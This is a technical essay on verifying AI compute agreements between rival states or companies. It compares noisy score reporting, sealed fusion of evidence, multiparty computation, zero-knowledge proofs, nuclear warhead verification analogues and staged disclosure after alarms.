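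Suppose each layer flips its pass/fail report with a probability of 27%, which gives ε = 1. A layer that would have passed now reports "fail" at least 27% of the time, so even a rule requiring four failures would flag more than 1% of compliant provers. The verifier has to require all five layers to fail, and with the best threshold this catches about 16% of violations instead of 92%. The privacy guarantee also weakens with every report, because the values of ε add up. Monthly reports from one layer would bring the total ε to 12 after a year, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 160,000.

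The noise must also be generated in a way that keeps the prover from choosing it and the verifier from learning it. Otherwise, the prover could cancel out a high score, or the verifier could subtract the noise and recover the score. One solution is for the prover to commit to a secret random number before the verifier sends another, and for a sealed device to derive the noise from both. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses similar coin-flip protocols wherever its equipment needs randomness that neither side controls.

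Adding noise once, to the sum, would reduce detection less than adding it to every score. With τ = 1, the verifier would miss 4.0% of violations. But this requires a trusted place to compute the sum, and if the parties have one, they don't need to release a noisy number.

### Combining the scores before disclosure

In *fusion before disclosure*, the layers send their full scores to a place that neither the prover nor the verifier can read. A program there adds the scores, compares the sum with 5.20 and releases one bit, pass or fail. The verifier misses 1.6% of violations, the same as if it had seen every score. Since a compliant prover fails only 1% of the time, each verdict reveals at most 0.08 bits on average, compared with 2.4 for five separate reports. Over a year of monthly verdicts, that is about 1 bit instead of 29.

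The table compares the methods described so far. The last column assumes that half the variance in each compliant score comes from the secret workload, and that the workload affects each layer independently. All false-alarm rates are 1%.

| What the verifier receives each round | Violations missed | Bits revealed about the workload |
|---|---|---|
| Five pass/fail reports | 8.0% | 0.7 |
| Five grades from 0 to 3 | 2.7% | 1.8 |
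| Five scores with added noise (τ = 0.66) | 8.0% | 1.5 |
| Five exact scores | 1.6% | 2.5 |
| One bit computed from the sum | 1.6% | 0.03 |

Fusion does better in both columns because it applies the threshold after adding the scores. The verifier can judge the prover from the total alone, and it needed the individual scores only because it was doing the addition itself.

There are three main ways to build such a place.

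In the enclosure approach, each layer encrypts its score so that only the enclosure can read it. With a commercial enclosure, both sides depend on secrets built into the chip. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the guarantee fails if those secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to vouch for its chips. Rival states might prefer Cankaya's auditing environment, where separate computers trusted by different parties must agree before anything leaves.

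**Multiparty computation.** Two computers can add numbers without either having access to them. Suppose a layer has a score of 1.20, written as 120. It picks a random number below 10,000, say 7,431, and sends that to the verifier's computer and 2,689 to the prover's. The two shares add up to 10,120, and dropping the 10,000 gives 120, but each share alone is just a random number. The other layers do the same. Each computer then adds its five shares. The two totals together would give the sum of the scores, so the computers keep them private and run a further protocol that outputs only whether the sum exceeds 520. Either computer could change a verdict by altering its shares, so practical versions attach a secret check value to each share.

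With some commitment schemes, anyone holding commitments to five numbers can compute a commitment to their sum. Each layer signs a commitment to its score and sends it to the verifier. The prover, who knows the scores, supplies a zero-knowledge proof that their sum is no more than 5.20. This proof is short and quick, unlike a proof about a whole training run, because it covers only one addition and one comparison. Without the layers' signatures, the prover could commit to any scores it liked.

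A sealed place can also combine raw measurements. In the earlier example with a power meter and a recomputation, subtracting one reading from the other raised the detection rate from 3% to 89%. The program could do this subtraction inside the sealed place and release only one bit. The quality of the combined evidence still depends on how well the instruments match. Kimpson and colleagues note that the energy an operation uses depends on the chip's firmware and cooling as well as its model.

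### Adding up unexplained information

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, shows where fusion could matter for a single layer. It would isolate the prover's computers so that all their traffic passes through a verifier-controlled device that records commitments to the encrypted data. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the prover must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

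The idea is that a prover doing secret work has to get the results out somehow. If a permitted computation gave a token a probability of *q*, the token carries

$$-\log_2 q \text{ bits}$$

that the permitted work doesn't explain. A token predicted with 99% confidence has room for about 0.01 bits of hidden message, and one predicted with 50% confidence has room for 1 bit. The better the prediction, the less a prover can smuggle out.

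The proposal offers three ways to repeat the computation confidentially. The prover's machine can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier's machine can do it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. All three protect the data during the recomputation, but the parties still have to decide what output to release, and that choice affects detection.

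If the verifier receives a pass for every answer with fewer than 10 unexplained bits, a prover could hide 9 bits in each of a million answers and send out more than a megabyte a day while passing every check. If honest answers averaged 2 unexplained bits, the average over a few hundred sampled answers would clearly reveal the leak. The recomputation could keep a running total and release one bit for the whole batch, indicating whether the average exceeds a limit. The verifier would receive fewer bits and catch more cheating than with a verdict on every answer.

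### The price of fusion

Combining the layers' evidence in one place makes that place a better target, because a thief who breaks in gets every layer's data rather than the single layer's data in one sensor's sealed box. Cankaya accepts that his auditing environment will have a larger attack surface than his network taps because it does all the complicated work. He thinks there is practically no tolerance for leaks from such an environment to the verifier, and that each additional environment adds a point of failure. Using fewer environments would mean moving sensitive data between buildings, but in his current design such data never leaves the monitored facility, even encrypted. A strict prover might therefore reject multiparty computation with a machine outside the facility, even though a single share reveals nothing.

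More code also means more to trust. Most of the code is in the programs that produce the scores, especially if they repeat AI computations, while a very simple circuit could add five numbers and compare the total with a threshold. Cankaya would divide this work between two devices. A small, simple *instructor* that its owner trusts holds the prover's claimed result, and a powerful *executor* that nobody needs to trust repeats the computation. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but not the claimed result, so even a compromised executor has to do the calculation to produce a match. As a precedent for small gatekeepers, he cites TrustGuard, a prototype that checks a processor's work before letting any output leave. Its hardware design took only 3,543 lines of code.

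The parties also need to agree in advance on how the program should weigh the evidence. Adding the scores requires them to decide how much an interview counts relative to a power reading, which nobody has the data to settle, whereas a vote requires only thresholds and a number of failures. With the scores sealed, the verifier can't easily notice that the model is wrong. If one layer's scores drifted upwards, the verifier would see only an unusual number of alarms. The program could cap each score before adding it, which would limit the effect of such errors without revealing anything more.

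Keeping the scores on record would let the parties correct the model and run it again. Cankaya wants his auditing environment to be programmable partly because a violator who fools today's software can't know what later software will look for. But each new run releases another bit. A verifier who could choose the weights might give all the weight to one layer and then find its score by moving the alarm level between runs. The parties would have to approve every change and count the runs.

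Finally, a fused alarm does not show which layer caused it, and often no single layer did. In the running example, the five scores average about 1.2 when their sum flags a compliant prover. A typical false alarm therefore comes from several slightly high readings rather than one broken sensor, and an engineer looking for a fault might find nothing wrong.

### Measurements that are safe to show

Fusion hides the scores and releases one bit. Nuclear researchers have tried the opposite approach, showing the inspector a detailed measurement that contains nothing secret. This is possible because the definition of zero knowledge doesn't limit the number of bits released. A compliant prover reveals nothing if the verifier could have produced equally convincing data alone, as it could with random noise of any length.

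Philippe, Goldston and colleagues demonstrated this in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. Their system compares an object with a reference warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile. Neutrons pass through the object into tubes filled with tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Ordinarily, the bubbles would form an image of the warhead.

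To prevent this, the host exposes the tubes to neutrons beforehand, in private, so that they already contain the negative of the reference warhead's image. If *N*<sub>max</sub> is the number of bubbles expected with nothing in the beam, and *N*<sub>ref</sub> and *N*<sub>item</sub> are the numbers expected behind the reference and the inspected item, the final number in each tube averages

$$(N_{\text{max}} - N_{\text{ref}}) + N_{\text{item}}$$

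If the item matches the reference, this equals *N*<sub>max</sub> in every tube, and the image is flat. The counts still vary randomly around *N*<sub>max</sub>, but they follow a Poisson distribution that depends only on that agreed number, so the inspector could have generated similar counts without measuring the item.

A dishonest host might prepare the negative of a fake so that the fake also looked flat. The inspector therefore decides at random which set of tubes goes with which item, including the reference. Suppose there are ten items, of which one is the reference and nine are fakes, and the host prepares nine sets of tubes to match the fakes. The deception works if the one honest set happens to go to the reference, which has a probability of 1 in 10. Otherwise at least one item meets the wrong set, and passes with some probability β. The host's chance of escaping is at most

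$$\frac{1}{n} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

For *n* = 10 and β = 10%, this is 19%. Three independent rounds would reduce it to 0.7%.

In the experiment, the researchers represented warheads with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a cover. They used seven tubes and an *N*<sub>max</sub> of about 1,200. They tested one item that matched the reference and four with altered patterns. They report that the method could confirm a matching item without revealing its design and distinguish items that differed significantly.

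Noise in the counts can also reveal information. If the host measured the reference warhead only once, random errors in that measurement would make the counts vary more in tubes where more neutrons got through. An inspector who saw enough matching items could use this extra variation to reconstruct the image. The host can prevent this by measuring the reference many times, but that doesn't protect information about a fake, because its image isn't flat.

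Other researchers use a mask. In the experiment by Vavrek and colleagues, radiation passed through the object and then through a foil whose thickness the host kept secret. The inspector saw full spectra but couldn't separate the effect of the foil from that of the object. The comparison used the same foil both times, so it needed only the difference between the two measurements divided by its uncertainty:

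$$\nu = \frac{T_{\text{candidate}} - T_{\text{template}}}{\sqrt{\delta T_{\text{candidate}}^2 + \delta T_{\text{template}}^2}}$$

*T* is the strength of the uranium signal and δ*T* is its uncertainty. For a genuine warhead, ν should be close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that this method isn't zero knowledge, because the inspector sees the masked spectra as well as ν. For example, if a warhead and a foil of the same material together blocked as much radiation as 30 mm of uranium, the inspector would know that the warhead contained less than that.

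*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) combines a mask with an analog barrier of the kind described earlier. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness disguises the signal, and the inspector sees only the neutron counts from two agreed energy windows. Only 15 of the circuit's roughly 500 large, ordinary components handle the raw signal, so both sides can concentrate their checks on those. Kowitt and colleagues leave open how the two sides would certify these 15 components, and note that someone could tamper with a component before delivery.

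### Whether recomputation residuals could be shown

In AI verification, the counterpart to the flat image is a *residual*, the difference between what the prover's machine did and what it should have done according to an honest recomputation. In the power example, the residual is the meter reading minus the recomputed energy, and for a compliant prover its mean is 0. If the two instruments' errors don't depend on the workload, a compliant prover's residual reveals nothing about the workload. The parties could show it to the verifier every day, to any number of digits. The verifier would keep the full 89% detection rate and could add up small discrepancies over time.

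The instruments would have to match very closely. If the verifier's machines use 2% less energy than the prover's for the same work, the residual contains 2% of the workload's energy. With the figures from that example, it reveals about 0.014 bits about each day's workload, compared with 3.3 bits for the meter reading itself. An average over many days would still show roughly how busy the cluster was.

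Rounding errors are less promising. Cankaya points out in his work on exact recomputation that the small numerical differences between two runs of a model are a fingerprint of the prover's hardware and software, so a company that keeps its software secret might not want a rival to see thousands of them. The margins that Karvonen and colleagues use have a similar weakness. An honest token can have a margin above zero only when the model was close to choosing another token, and how often that happens depends on the model and on what its customers ask.

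If the auditor reproduced the prover's exact conditions inside a sealed environment, the rounding differences would disappear and the residual would be zero for every honest answer. It would be safe to show, but it would give no more information than a pass. Residuals could therefore help most with physical measurements, where some noise always remains. Researchers could test how safe they are by training a classifier to guess the workload, chip and software from honest provers' residuals alone. No published study appears to have done this.

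### More detail after an alarm

Under *staged disclosure*, the verifier normally receives one bit and gets more only after an alarm. Cankaya argues that the parties must agree on the escalating steps beforehand, and that the steps must end by attributing the problem to either a technical fault or malice. Otherwise, a violator could dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse because the verifier treated every malfunction as cheating.

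A first alarm is weak evidence when violations are rare. If one prover in a hundred cheats, half of all alarms from the fused check would be false, even though it has a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 98% of violations. The parties could escalate in this order:

1. The program repeats the fused check on different records that the prover committed to before the alarm. If the errors are independent and the violation lasted long enough to affect both sets, only 0.01% of compliant provers fail twice, while 97% of violators do. This costs one more bit.
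2. The verifier learns which layers had high scores, and engineers check that equipment.
3. The verifier sees the scores themselves, or the hashes of the suspicious records.
4. Somebody examines the records. *If you can't trust then verify*, a summary of Cankaya's proposal, suggests that a neutral third party's computer inside the audit environment could judge how serious the problem is, or that a team of people could come to analyse the data.

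This procedure makes false alarms much less harmful. Suppose the first stage is the majority vote, and the verifier sees the five scores only if the vote raises an alarm. If the verifier then accuses the prover only when the sum of the scores also exceeds 5.20, it would clear nearly three in five of the compliant provers that the vote flagged, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.4%. It would wrongly clear only about 0.2% of violators.

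But the miss rate would still be about 8%, because a violator who passes the first stage never reaches the second. Five near misses of 1.2 would stay sealed, and so would the scores of a violator who knew the thresholds and kept just below each one. Disclosing more detail in later stages can't help with these cases.

The parties could make the first stage more sensitive by unsealing the scores after at least two failures out of five. If the verifier still made accusations only when the sum exceeded 5.20, the miss rate would fall to about 2.1%. However, a compliant prover would have to reveal its scores in 9% of rounds on average, or about once a year with monthly checks. That may be acceptable if the scores are only mildly sensitive.

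Another option is to unseal some rounds at random, whether or not there was an alarm. If each month's round had a 5% chance of being unsealed, a violator who stayed just below every threshold for two years would have a 71% chance of at least one unsealed round. A compliant prover would reveal its scores about once every 20 months. The prover must not know in advance which rounds the verifier will see.

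Fusion before disclosure handles near misses more efficiently, because the program has access to every score in every round. Staged disclosure would then provide a way to find out why an alarm occurred, which fusion lacks. A compliant prover with monthly checks would reach the second stage about once in eight years.

Escalation also gives a dishonest verifier a reason to cause false alarms. It could make its computer disagree with the others, or its sensor report a false score, to see what is behind the next seal. The repeated check gives some protection, since the verifier's equipment would have to give a false result again while the prover was watching for it. Sending the details to a third party first would give more protection, if the two rivals could find one they both trusted.
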